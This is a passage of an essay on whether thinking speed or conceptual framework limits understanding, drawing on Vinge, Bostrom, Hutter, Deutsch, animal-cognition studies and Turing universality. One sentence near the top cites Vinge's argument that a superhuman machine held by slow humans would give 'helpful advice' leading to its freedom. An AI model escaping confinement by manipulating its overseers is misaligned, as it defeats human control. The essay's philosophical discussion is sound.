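# Whether Thinking Speed or Conceptual Framework Limits a Mind's Understanding

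## What is the difference between thinking faster and thinking with other concepts?

A mind can come to understand more by thinking faster, which gets it through more steps of thought in an hour, or by acquiring concepts it lacked, which lets it think in different terms. Whether both eventually lead to the same understanding is a question for the philosophy of mind, the theory of computation and psychology. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up when they tried to describe a machine much smarter than people. Some hold that enough speed makes up for any missing concept, because a fast mind can work out whatever a mind with better concepts sees at once. Others hold that a mind with the wrong concepts would keep missing the same insights however fast it ran.

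### One problem in two notations

To multiply 28 by 37, a clerk who uses Arabic numerals multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. That makes four products (8 × 7, 8 × 30, 20 × 7 and 20 × 30), which add up to 1,036. In Roman numerals the problem is XXVIII times XXXVII. Each number has six letters, so the same method takes 36 products. They come to six Cs, five Ls, thirteen Xs, five Vs, six Is and one XXV, which the clerk then has to combine into MXXXVI.

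Nine times as many products need not take nine times as much work, since for numbers below a hundred the Roman clerk needs to know only ten product facts, the pairs that I, V, X and L can form, while the Arabic clerk needs forty-five. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modelled addition and multiplication in both systems and concluded, against a common view, that the two are computationally similar. They found trade-offs between the notation, the procedure and the resources a person has available. The example compares only one method in two notations, so it can't be used to judge Roman arithmetic as a whole.

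Suppose the Roman clerk's brain ran nine times as fast. If we count only the products each clerk has to compute, the two would now finish together. The Roman clerk has gained *processing speed*, which is the number of steps of thought a mind completes per unit of outside time, with everything else about the mind unchanged. The Arabic clerk thinks no faster than before but has a different *conceptual framework*, or *ontology*, which is the stock of concepts a mind uses to represent the world and state its hypotheses. The extra concept here is that a digit's value depends on its place. Rewriting XXVIII as 28 is a *representation change*, which means describing the same problem in other terms. The digit 8 is an *abstraction*, or *chunk*, because it replaces VIII with one sign that later steps can treat as a single unit.

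Both clerks have a recipe, so neither has to look for anything. Someone without a recipe who wants to know which two numbers multiply to 1,036 must *search*, which means generating candidates from the concepts they already have and testing them one after another. Speed helps directly here, because a searcher who is ten times faster tests ten times as many candidates in an hour.

A mind's *primitives* are the concepts it does not build out of others, and its *expressive power* is the set of thoughts it can build from them, at any length. Its *practical reach* is the part of that set it can find and hold with its actual time and memory. For example, the seven letters used in Roman numerals, taken as primitives, can express every whole number from one upwards, just as the Arabic digits can. But a million written this way is a row of a thousand Ms, which is too long for anyone to do much with.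 No arrangement of the letters, however long, stands for zero. Much of the argument about speed and concepts is over whether a missing insight is beyond a mind's practical reach, like the million, or beyond its expressive power, like zero.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew the distinction in passing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He asked the reader to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge called this fast-thinking form of superhuman intelligence "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such an entity would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens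 of thousands of years of thought.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that surpasses the human one in some way beyond running faster. He admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind, a mind that is only faster. "Weak" is relative to the strong form and does not imply that a fast mind would be easy to handle, since his own prison argument depends only on the weak kind.

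### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded Vinge's two categories to three. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines a *speed superintelligence* as one that does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

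A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that the notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he explains it by comparison with other animals and with people who have one narrow deficit. People with congenital amusia, for example, cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, yet they do normally in most other respects. They lack some specialised circuitry, not general processing power. Bostrom infers that there may be talents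 no human has that another mind could have with no more computing power than a brain.

The inference partly supports his view, since it makes it plausible that a mind's abilities depend on how it is organised as well as on how much computing it does. But recognising a tune is closer to perceiving something than to having an idea, and someone with amusia can still study acoustics and understand what a melody is. The case therefore does not show that anyone is incapable of a whole kind of thought.

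Working memory is a clearer example. Bostrom puts human working memory at about four or five chunks, and suggests that a mind with room for more might immediately grasp relationships that people can work out only by slow calculation. He cites research showing that categories defined by a logical rule get harder to learn as the shortest formula for the rule gets longer, and that formulas of only three or four terms are already very hard. A sped-up human could still hold only four or five chunks at once, so by the definitions above, extra working memory is an improvement in quality.

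Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by two kinds of reach. *Indirect reach* is what a mind could achieve by any route, including by first building a different sort of mind. He holds that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually build any form of superintelligence. *Direct reach* is what a mind can do as it stands, and Bostrom doubts that the three forms can be definitively ranked by it. Other things being equal, speed is best for long chains of steps that must be done in order, and a collective is best for work that divides into parts or needs many perspectives. He considers quality the most capable "in some vague sense," because it could solve problems that, for practical purposes, the other two could not.

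Indirect reach is equal only if a fast mind can design a better mind, either directly or through steps that are each within its direct reach. This is plausible for a sped-up human, and Bostrom more or less takes it for granted, but it would need an argument for a mind with a much poorer stock of concepts.

He also hedges on whether a very fast human would arrive at a new conceptual framework. After placing some problems beyond the direct reach of speed, he describes problems that a quality superintelligence could solve, "and perhaps" a speed superintelligence too, but that a loosely organised crowd could not. Their parts all depend on one another, so nobody can check a partial solution, and solving them may require representational frameworks too deep for present humans.

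*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, illustrates the contrast with a baker, who could improve by baking the same cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It argues that speed could supply most of what collective intelligence offers. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. A possible exception is that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could, according to the guide, use varied approaches at different times. That reply works only if a mind can take up another approach when it needs one, which anyone who thinks concepts are the limit will deny.

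### Two readings of "a faster mind"

The definition of processing speed holds everything else about the mind "unchanged", which can mean two things. On the *frozen reading*, the mind has only the concepts it had before it was sped up. It works through more combinations of them, so its practical reach grows towards the limit of its expressive power but never passes it. On the *growing reading*, the mind goes on working in the same way. Forming new concepts is part of how a human mind works, so a faster mind forms them faster too. If it did a thousand years of thinking in a day, it would form whatever new concepts it would otherwise have formed over a thousand years.

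Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, argues against Bostrom that speed alone cannot be sufficient for superintelligence, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them superintelligent. This is right about machines limited to a few fixed operations. But the argument doesn't apply to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which starts with everything a human mind can do, including learning. A faithful copy of a brain would keep acquiring concepts unless someone prevented it.

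In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that a mind of constant capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster would experience those years in a day or two. But a person of fixed capacity keeps learning new concepts throughout life, so a mind could keep its architecture and still change the concepts it thinks with. Nobody has had the chance to observe whether that learning would stop after a thousand years, or a hundred thousand.

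Much of the dispute depends on which reading a writer has in mind. The sceptic about speed is clearly right on the frozen reading, at least where an insight needs a primitive that the mind lacks. The defender of speed has a stronger case on the growing reading, because a fast enough human could have worked out sooner every concept that people have worked out for themselves. Both can be right, but they may still disagree about whether the human way of forming concepts has limits that more time would not lift. Bostrom's claim for quality over speed needs such limits, at least in practice, because his fast mind is a human one that learns.

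### Finding an insight and grasping it

Saying that a mind "misses" an insight can also mean either that it fails to *find* the idea unaided or that it fails to *grasp* the idea once somebody explains it. Schoolchildren learn to write numbers with place value, but very few people have ever invented such a system. A mind may therefore be able to grasp many ideas that it could not find, and evidence about one ability is weak evidence about the other.

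Bostrom's description of the hard problems mentions frameworks too deep or too complicated for people "to discover or use effectively". This covers both failing to find a framework and failing to grasp it after someone has explained it. That people would fail to grasp it is a much stronger claim, and his example supports only the weaker one. He writes that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that can perform any computation given unlimited time and memory, but would presumably never develop general relativity independently. The example leaves open how much of the theory such a person could learn from a patient teacher.

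Failures to grasp an insight are also hard to document, because nobody can give an example of one that no human could understand. Bostrom suggests in a note that people may lack the brains even to conceive of some tasks that are beyond them, and he may be right. The strongest form of his thesis therefore has to rest on analogy, while anyone can test claims about finding insights by watching where people and other thinkers get stuck and whether a hint helps.

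### A third limit: observations

Neither faster thinking nor new concepts can solve some problems, because the facts needed to solve them have not been gathered yet. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) made this objection to people who expected a superhuman machine to transform the world within days. He used "thinkism" to mean the idea that solving a problem only requires thinking about it smartly enough. He argued that no one will discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and contemplating them. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Faster simulations don't remove the delay, because someone still has to check them against the real thing, which takes calendar time.

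Kelly is right that thought cannot replace missing data, but he goes too far when he treats the existing data, without evidence, as nearly used up. We don't know how much a better mind could learn from papers already published. Kelly grants that such a mind would ask questions no human would ask, which is a large part of having other concepts. His argument also doesn't apply to mathematics, where everything needed to settle a question may be available from the start. Most importantly, the argument doesn't favour either speed or concepts, because a shortage of observations limits both a faster mind and one with other concepts.

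In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out how speed and observation trade off by considering what happens when either an agent or the environment it interacts with speeds up.

If an agent and its environment speed up equally, nothing changes between them, and without an outside clock neither the agent nor anything in its world could tell. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action it takes and has less time to think about it. Hutter gives the example of an office with very slow colleagues. Making them faster raises your output, and to you it is the same as slowing yourself down. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each observation, so its decisions are better reasoned. But it receives less information for each hour of its own time, so by that measure its decisions are less well informed.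 A chemist who thought a thousand times faster than now would wait about nineteen subjective years for the result of a one-week experiment.

Hutter expects that an agent with limited computing power can use only so much information, even with instant access to all of it. He thinks a limited amount of information may also support only so much useful thought, but he finds this second limit much less clear. More computing helps only if the agent's procedure uses it well. Some procedures reach the best possible answer in well-defined search and planning problems if they run long enough. In more realistic situations, which usually involve learning, many level off below the best answer.

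He then asks whether, if two programs give the same output for every input, the faster one is more intelligent. Hutter leaves the question open and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. His preferred definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, suggests that the two programs are equally intelligent if only their responses matter. In his example of a world that consists entirely of noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and a perfect player who becomes a million times faster plays no better. But if the environment doesn't wait for an answer, the slower program will sometimes respond too late, and the two will no longer behave identically. In chess under a time limit, for example, a faster program can look further ahead and choose a different move.

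The two clerks fit Hutter's description as well. They give the same answers to the same multiplications, and if the Roman clerk worked nine times as fast, both would take the same time on 28 times 37, counting only the time spent on products. An observer who timed them on that problem could not tell which had the better notation and which the faster brain, but other problems would reveal the difference. XI times XI takes four products in either system, so the sped-up Roman clerk would finish it in a ninth of the time. On 88 times 88 the Roman method needs 64 products against four, so the same clerk would finish later. Thinking faster shortens every task by the same factor, whereas a change of concepts can greatly shorten one task and leave another unchanged.

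## Would a dog's mind, sped up, ever reach a human insight?

When Vinge asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" at very high speed would add up to any human insight, he gave no answer, but he clearly expected a no. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A dog's mind that lived through a thousand years of its own time would reach no human insight.
2. So speed alone does not carry a mind across a difference in kind, such as the one between dogs and people.
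3. Some possible mind differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's, so a sped-up human might miss insights that this other mind would reach.

At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take just under nine hours. But a dog running that fast in an ordinary house would wait more than 1,300 years of its own time between breakfast and dinner, and would learn very little. The "living" in Vinge's question has to mean that the dog's surroundings speed up as well. As Hutter points out, if an agent and its environment speed up together, nothing changes between them, so Vinge is in effect describing an ordinary dog that lives for a thousand years.

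In the original text, though not in the magazine version, Vinge added that we might see something different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. So he allowed that speed could greatly help a mind with the right wiring, but he did not say what the rewiring would have to change. Breeding is one slow way to rewire an animal, but Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes Darwin's guess that the gap between ape and human minds would stay immense even if an ape had improved as much as the dog has over the wolf.

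### Relations between relations

Nobody can speed up a dog's mind, as Vinge imagined, and most of the relevant research is on apes, monkeys and birds rather than dogs. That research shows what these animals fail to learn after long practice, but psychologists disagree about why they fail.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in what they can represent. Animals are good at relations they can perceive, such as which of two rivals won a fight, but the paper claims that only humans can treat a relation as a thing in its own right and compare it with other relations. A preschool child understands that a nest is to a bird as a doghouse is to a dog, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. To do this, the child has to separate the role (home) from whatever fills it. If animals cannot do that, there are whole families of thoughts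 they cannot represent, and a longer search would not find them.

Part of their case rests on an experiment from 2001 by Fagot and colleagues, with two baboons and two people. The subject saw a sample array of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and then had to pick another array that showed the same relation. Both species learned the task and carried it over to new icons. Then the experimenters cut the sample to two icons. This made almost no difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched, but fell to chance level when the icons differed.

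This pattern makes sense if the baboons had learned to judge how much variety an array contains. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for sixteen different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and zero for any number of identical ones. By this measure, two different icons are much closer to "same" than sixteen different icons are. Most people instead draw a yes-or-no distinction between "same" and "different", which works for any number of icons.

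In another study, baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or neither was. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials to get 80 per cent of new pairs right. Penn and colleagues infer that the baboons had no general idea of sameness to bring from one task to the other.

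The trap tube is a transparent tube with food inside and a hole in the middle. An animal uses a stick to push the food out, and loses the food if it pushes it over the hole. After about 90 trials, one of four capuchin monkeys had learned to push the food away from the hole. It kept avoiding the hole even when the experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole faced up and could no longer catch anything. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the task as adults, but none of the seven treated the upward-facing hole differently from the original one. Three-year-old children solve the original task in a few trials.

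The upturned tube is weaker evidence than the rest, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. The baboons' sharp drop in performance with two icons is harder to dismiss, because their errors lost them rewards.

### Room for four things at once

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, look at many of the same tasks and reach the opposite conclusion. They think human evolution expanded a general capacity to store information and pass it between memory, attention and learning, and that this led to new kinds of thought without giving humans a special kind of representation.

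If they are right, animals should lag behind people even on tasks that don't involve language, tools or other minds, and they do. In one task the animal finds food by tipping over the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get 90 per cent right, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons, the closest animals to dogs in the comparison, were still at chance after 4,800 trials.

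Memory for sequences shows a similar gap. When tapping locations in the order shown, baboons were reliably above chance only with three or four items, while people managed up to six. Researchers also raised a bonobo and a child with similar training on a symbol keyboard and tested both at the age of two. Over nine months, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "put some water in the coke" from its reverse, but had trouble with requests that named two things, such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

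Cantlon and Piantadosi explain why a little more memory could make such a difference. A learner with room for only three items can never see the pattern in ABAB, because neither AB nor ABA shows that the pair AB repeats. They tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, the rule is no shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner can only memorise. Rules become useful once the learner can hold more than about four or five items. An analogy also needs four items, because it compares one pair of things with another pair.

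A theorem about computers also suggests that speed cannot overcome some limits on a mind. A *regular* pattern is one that a machine can check with a fixed number of memory states. A row of As followed by equally many Bs is not regular, because the machine has to count the As and there can be any number of them. A machine whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only regular patterns. This is true however long the machine runs, so speed cannot make up for the missing memory. But the theorem concerns idealised machines and inputs of unlimited length, so we can infer little from it about where a dog's limit lies.

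Cantlon and Piantadosi's own evidence poses a problem for this account. Chimpanzees who had practised for a year, at about 200 trials a week, saw numerals flash on a screen for less than a second and then touched their locations in order. With five numerals, they scored within the human range. If chimpanzees can hold five items in memory, their trouble with analogies, which involve four, can't be due only to a lack of room. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that relating four things takes more capacity than remembering where five things were. But Penn and colleagues say that chimpanzees lack the ability to relate things, so the two accounts would then be much more similar than they look.

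Researchers also disagree about the role of symbols. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, chimpanzees who have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match relations to relations because a token represents a relation as a single item that is easier to hold in mind. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass such tests using a single measure of variety, which discards the structure that an analogy depends on. Partial success in animals fits both views, so a better test would be to change an animal's capacity and see whether its rules change too. Cantlon and Piantadosi list causal tests of this kind as work still to do.

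The gap may also look more like a difference in kind than it is. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a published reply to Penn and colleagues, attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives and calls it premature to trace all the differences to one trait. If the intermediate species were still alive, we might see a series of small steps.

It makes little difference to Vinge's dog who is right, because more years of thinking would give it neither a new way of representing relations nor room for more items. Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity as information per unit of time, so a faster brain has more capacity by definition. But their argument about ABAB depends on how many items a mind holds at once, which speed does not change. Faster thinking would not make memories last longer in any useful sense either, since they would fade after the same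 number of steps of thought.

### What a thousand years could supply

The dog differs from an educated person in much more than speed. It has less working memory and no language, and it has not inherited thousands of years of other people's ideas. Vinge's example changes only the time available, so whether the dog could reach a human insight depends on which of these differences more time could remove.

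Speeding up a dog's mind could certainly give it more practice. At sixty trials a day, the baboons' 14,576 trials would take eight months, and a thousand years would allow almost 22 million. With that much time, an animal could master anything it learns slowly but steadily. Some of the most impressive-sounding differences between species are differences in learning rate, which extra time makes up for. It is less clear whether more time would have helped the cats and raccoons. They may have needed 50,000 trials, or no number may have been enough.

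Practice can improve performance within a fixed working memory limit, as it did for the chimpanzees with their numerals. An animal could in principle get around the limit by grouping several items into one chunk, but it would first have to see the pattern that makes them worth grouping.

With patient teachers living at its speed, the dog might learn many words, but it seems less likely to learn to form sentences. *Why language really is not a communication system* puts the vocabulary of animals in language projects at about 300 words, against 6,000 for a six-year-old child. A thousand years might close that gap, but apes with more than four years of training still produced about 1.6 words at a time. Penn and colleagues add that decades of such projects have not made the animals any better at reasoning about hidden causes or other minds.

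They also doubt that language is what makes the human mind different. They describe a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences but still managed the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning. But he had used language for decades, which may have permanently shaped his brain. Deaf children who invent their own sign languages are a better case, because nobody taught them the grammar. Still, animals' failures so far may be partly due to inadequate teaching. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that we do not yet know which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and suggests that animals who had those experiences might get further.

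Culture complicates the comparison most. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes more from sharing information across communities and generations than from anyone's innate intelligence. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, psychologists whom Penn and colleagues dispute, argued that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would end up with cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. On that view, Vinge's comparison is unfair because it sets a solitary dog against a person who has inherited place value, writing and much else. The fair comparison would be with a solitary human who also has a thousand years and no teachers.

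We do not know how much a human living alone for a thousand years would work out, but the archaeological record suggests that a thousand years is not long. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks made by some of the first modern humans in central Europe. It estimates that the marks could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, which appeared some 35,000 years later. This is an upper limit, and nobody knows what the marks meant. But if the estimate is right, people were capable of such a system for tens of thousands of years before they used it for anything like writing. A human living alone for a thousand years would therefore miss many human insights too.

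Culture can't be the whole difference, though. Penn and colleagues point out that some animals in language projects received as much care and teaching as human children do. These animals had access to human culture but took in little of it. So a long-lived dog among sped-up people would probably learn many words and tricks, but the evidence gives no reason to expect an analogy from it, let alone a proof. This supports Vinge's expectation about the dog, though failing to grasp insights that others demonstrate is a more severe limitation than failing to find them alone.

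### From dogs and people to people and beyond

Even if a sped-up dog would never reach a human insight, that doesn't show that a sped-up human would be stuck in the same way. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the arrival of superhuman minds would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". This analogy illustrates the idea that humans have such a limit, but gives no reason to believe it.

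One reply, a version of which the physicist David Deutsch defends, is that humans have crossed a threshold beyond which minds differ only in degree. The work on animals offers some support, although neither group of psychologists draws this conclusion. If Penn and colleagues are right, people can treat a relation as a thing, relate it to others, and do the same with the result, over and over. It isn't obvious what further operation a mind could acquire. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, people can hold in mind the four or so items at which patterns begin to appear.

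Cantlon and Piantadosi think some patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. Their example is the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which most readers cannot follow. But anyone with a pencil and a minute can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator and the senator laughed. Time and paper help people past this limit, but paper wouldn't help a dog. So at least some human limits are unlike the dog's, and a sped-up human would have the time to get past them.

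The threshold reply works only if the threshold humans crossed is the last one. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the same history to argue the other way. The transition from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual but fast by evolutionary standards. The page takes this as a sign that more intelligence can bring sudden large gains, and argues that the same could happen with machines. Knowing of one threshold doesn't tell us whether there are others. A learner with room for three items would see no sign that it was missing ABAB, and we might be missing something in the same way.

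Anyone who talks of thresholds assumes that minds can be ranked, with dogs below us and something else above. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* makes this assumption explicit by proposing to place human intelligence on a scale from zero to whatever is physically possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. Like Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. To get a single score, someone has to choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and other choices that are about as plausible could give a very different result.

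Kevin Kelly had made a similar case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He listed eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and argued that there is no scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. He noted that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do.

Minds can still be ranked on a single kind of ability, such as learning an arbitrary rule. In tests of this ability, apes learn faster than Old World monkeys, Old World monkeys learn faster than lemurs and their relatives, and young children learn far faster than any of them. One mind can also be better than another at every task in some area, and it then ranks higher in that area however the tasks are weighted.

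Without a single scale for ranking minds, the claim that some mind stands as far above us as we stand above dogs has no definite meaning. But Vinge's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that some other mind would reach one insight that a fast human would not, and if minds can differ in very many directions, there are more ways for such a mind to exist. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are counting abilities, and a mind can have an ability that people lack without having an idea that people cannot reach. Some fish can sense electric fields in the water around them, which no person can do at any thinking speed, yet people worked out what an electric field is.

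## Could a human mind understand anything, given enough time?

David Deutsch thinks that people could in time find and understand the explanation of anything that has one, as they did with electric fields. He calls people *universal explainers*. In his view, minds that can explain things at all differ only in speed, memory and acquired knowledge, so no alien or machine could have an idea that people could never understand. His argument begins with a discovery about computers.

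### One machine that does the work of all the others

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing tried to describe everything a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper. His imaginary clerk looks at one square of a long paper strip at a time. Each square holds one of a finite number of symbols, and the clerk is always in one of a finite number of states of mind. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what the clerk writes in the square, whether they move left or right, and which state they enter next. A *Turing machine* is any device that works like this.

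Machines with different tables do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing found that a machine with a single table, the *universal* machine, can do the work of all the others. If somebody writes another machine's table on the strip as a row of symbols, followed by that machine's input, the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out. It is slower than the machine it imitates but arrives at the same answer. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that a person could by following definite rules. If so, a universal machine with enough paper and time can perform any computation, and extra parts or rules would not let it compute anything more.

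Rule and Piantadosi (2025) point out in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that a universal machine can be very simple. Some need fewer than two dozen rules. One such system, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares that all change at once. Each square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. One rule, for example, turns a black square white if both its neighbours are black. With the right starting row, these eight rules can run any program.

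Rule and Piantadosi believe that human minds are universal too, partly because Turing designed his machine as a model of what a person can do. People also learn systems that are provably universal, including ordinary programming languages, and can reason about how programs in them will behave. Rule and Piantadosi argue that only a universal mind could do this. They also assume that the mind is a computation. Since concepts are part of the mind, every concept is then also a computation, and a universal mind can already express all of them. They conclude that people have "no expressive power left to gain".

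If Rule and Piantadosi are right, human thought has no gaps like the missing zero in Roman numerals. Any idea people have missed is more like the million, which was out of reach only in practice.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch gave a short version of his argument in *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He divides the question into hardware and software. He says a brain's hardware can run any program, limited only by its speed and memory, and he thinks people can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argues, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

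The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics because their brains are adapted to concepts that ours are not, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain is only a computer, connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. If someone were born without the part of the brain needed for love, or for mathematical insight, engineers could in principle supply an artificial one.

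But if a person needs a new brain part before they can have an idea, time alone is not enough. Adding parts belongs to what Bostrom calls indirect reach, which he already grants is equal. For direct reach, Deutsch has to say that an unmodified person could imitate the missing part in software, only more slowly.

Deutsch uses software to explain most differences between people. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and that some of them could not add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that so many people can't all have defective brains, so the difference must lie in what they have learned and want to learn. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives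 had to emigrate, so they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that much of the difference in IQ between people is inborn. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait that identical twins share and researchers have not measured. This is possible, but he offered no evidence for it. His main claim doesn't depend on this explanation, because people could inherit large differences in speed and memory and still be able to understand the same things eventually.

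Deutsch's view of apes raises a more serious problem. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. If he's right, apes have good enough hardware and lack only the program, so whatever makes people universal explainers must be in their software. Turing's result doesn't tell us which programs can explain things, since even a system that explains nothing, such as the cellular automaton Rule 110, can be computationally universal.

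Deutsch also argues, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than a myth, because we could suppose anything we liked about it. That is a good reason not to include such a realm in our picture of the world, but it doesn't show that none exists. Such a realm also wouldn't be supernatural, because other minds could explain it.

### Running a program without understanding it

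Suppose somebody wrote down the program of a mind much smarter than ours. A person with enough paper could run it by hand, one trivial step at a time, and would eventually write down whatever the smarter mind would have concluded. If a second of that mind's thinking took a million billion steps, the person would need about 32 million years to reproduce it at one step per second. They might still have no idea what the symbols meant.

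The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook written in English to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. The replies are so good that people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the person in the room understands none of the conversation. Many philosophers answer that the whole system, including the rulebook and the paper, understands Chinese. They may be right, but this doesn't help Deutsch, because it attributes the understanding to the system, and the question was whether the person could understand.

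Rule and Piantadosi think a human mind can construct almost any computation, run it as part of its own thinking and analyse it, rather than just follow its rules mechanically. Children often learn long division as a meaningless routine and only later see why it works. Someone who studied the smarter mind's program for long enough might come to understand it in the same way.

However, the evidence for this comes from very simple systems or from programs that people wrote for other people to read. Turing's 1936 work also shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no one can analyse every program completely. This limit applies to all computing minds, including ones smarter than ours. It shows that a mind could run every program and still be unable to find out everything about what those programs do.

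### Finite memory and a finite life

In Turing's model, the clerk can be in only a finite number of states, but the supply of paper is unlimited. The clerk and the paper together are universal. An actual person has a small working memory and a few decades to think. Computer scientists have proved that substantially more time or memory always lets a machine solve some problems it couldn't solve with less. Every real mind therefore has problems it can't solve, even if its primitives are universal.

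Rule and Piantadosi accept this but argue that people get around the limits by chunking. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that requires six. If it names two groups of three symbols, the same thought requires only the two names. By building chunks from earlier chunks, the mind can form ideas it couldn't have held in their original form. A small working memory therefore doesn't by itself determine which ideas a mind can't understand.

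But this mind, like an animal, may see no reason to group those symbols until it already has the thought that needs them. Chunking works well when the pieces of an idea are useful on their own, as digits and place value are in arithmetic, but less well for the problems Bostrom describes, whose parts all depend on one another.

Deutsch also accepts that time and memory are limited. He mentions that some travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He replies that people can add as much hardware as any other mind could. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's memory and speed so easily, and nobody has yet done it. In any case, extra working memory counts as an improvement in a mind's quality, so Deutsch's reply doesn't show that more speed would be enough.

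Slow thinking can also put a problem permanently out of reach. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) gives the example of a problem that people must solve to remain able to solve problems at all. If a society needs 300 years to work out how to prevent a catastrophe that is 200 years away, it will never find the answer. A society with the same concepts would find it if it thought fast enough.

### Expressing every idea and finding the right one

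Rule and Piantadosi use a word processor to illustrate the difference between what a system can express and what it already has. A word processor can express every book that anyone could write in its alphabet, but it doesn't already contain those books. J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit*, for example, has about 489,000 characters. Allowing for the regularities of English, Rule and Piantadosi estimate that specifying the text takes about 587,000 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With an ordinary word processor, the person typing has to supply nearly all of those bits.

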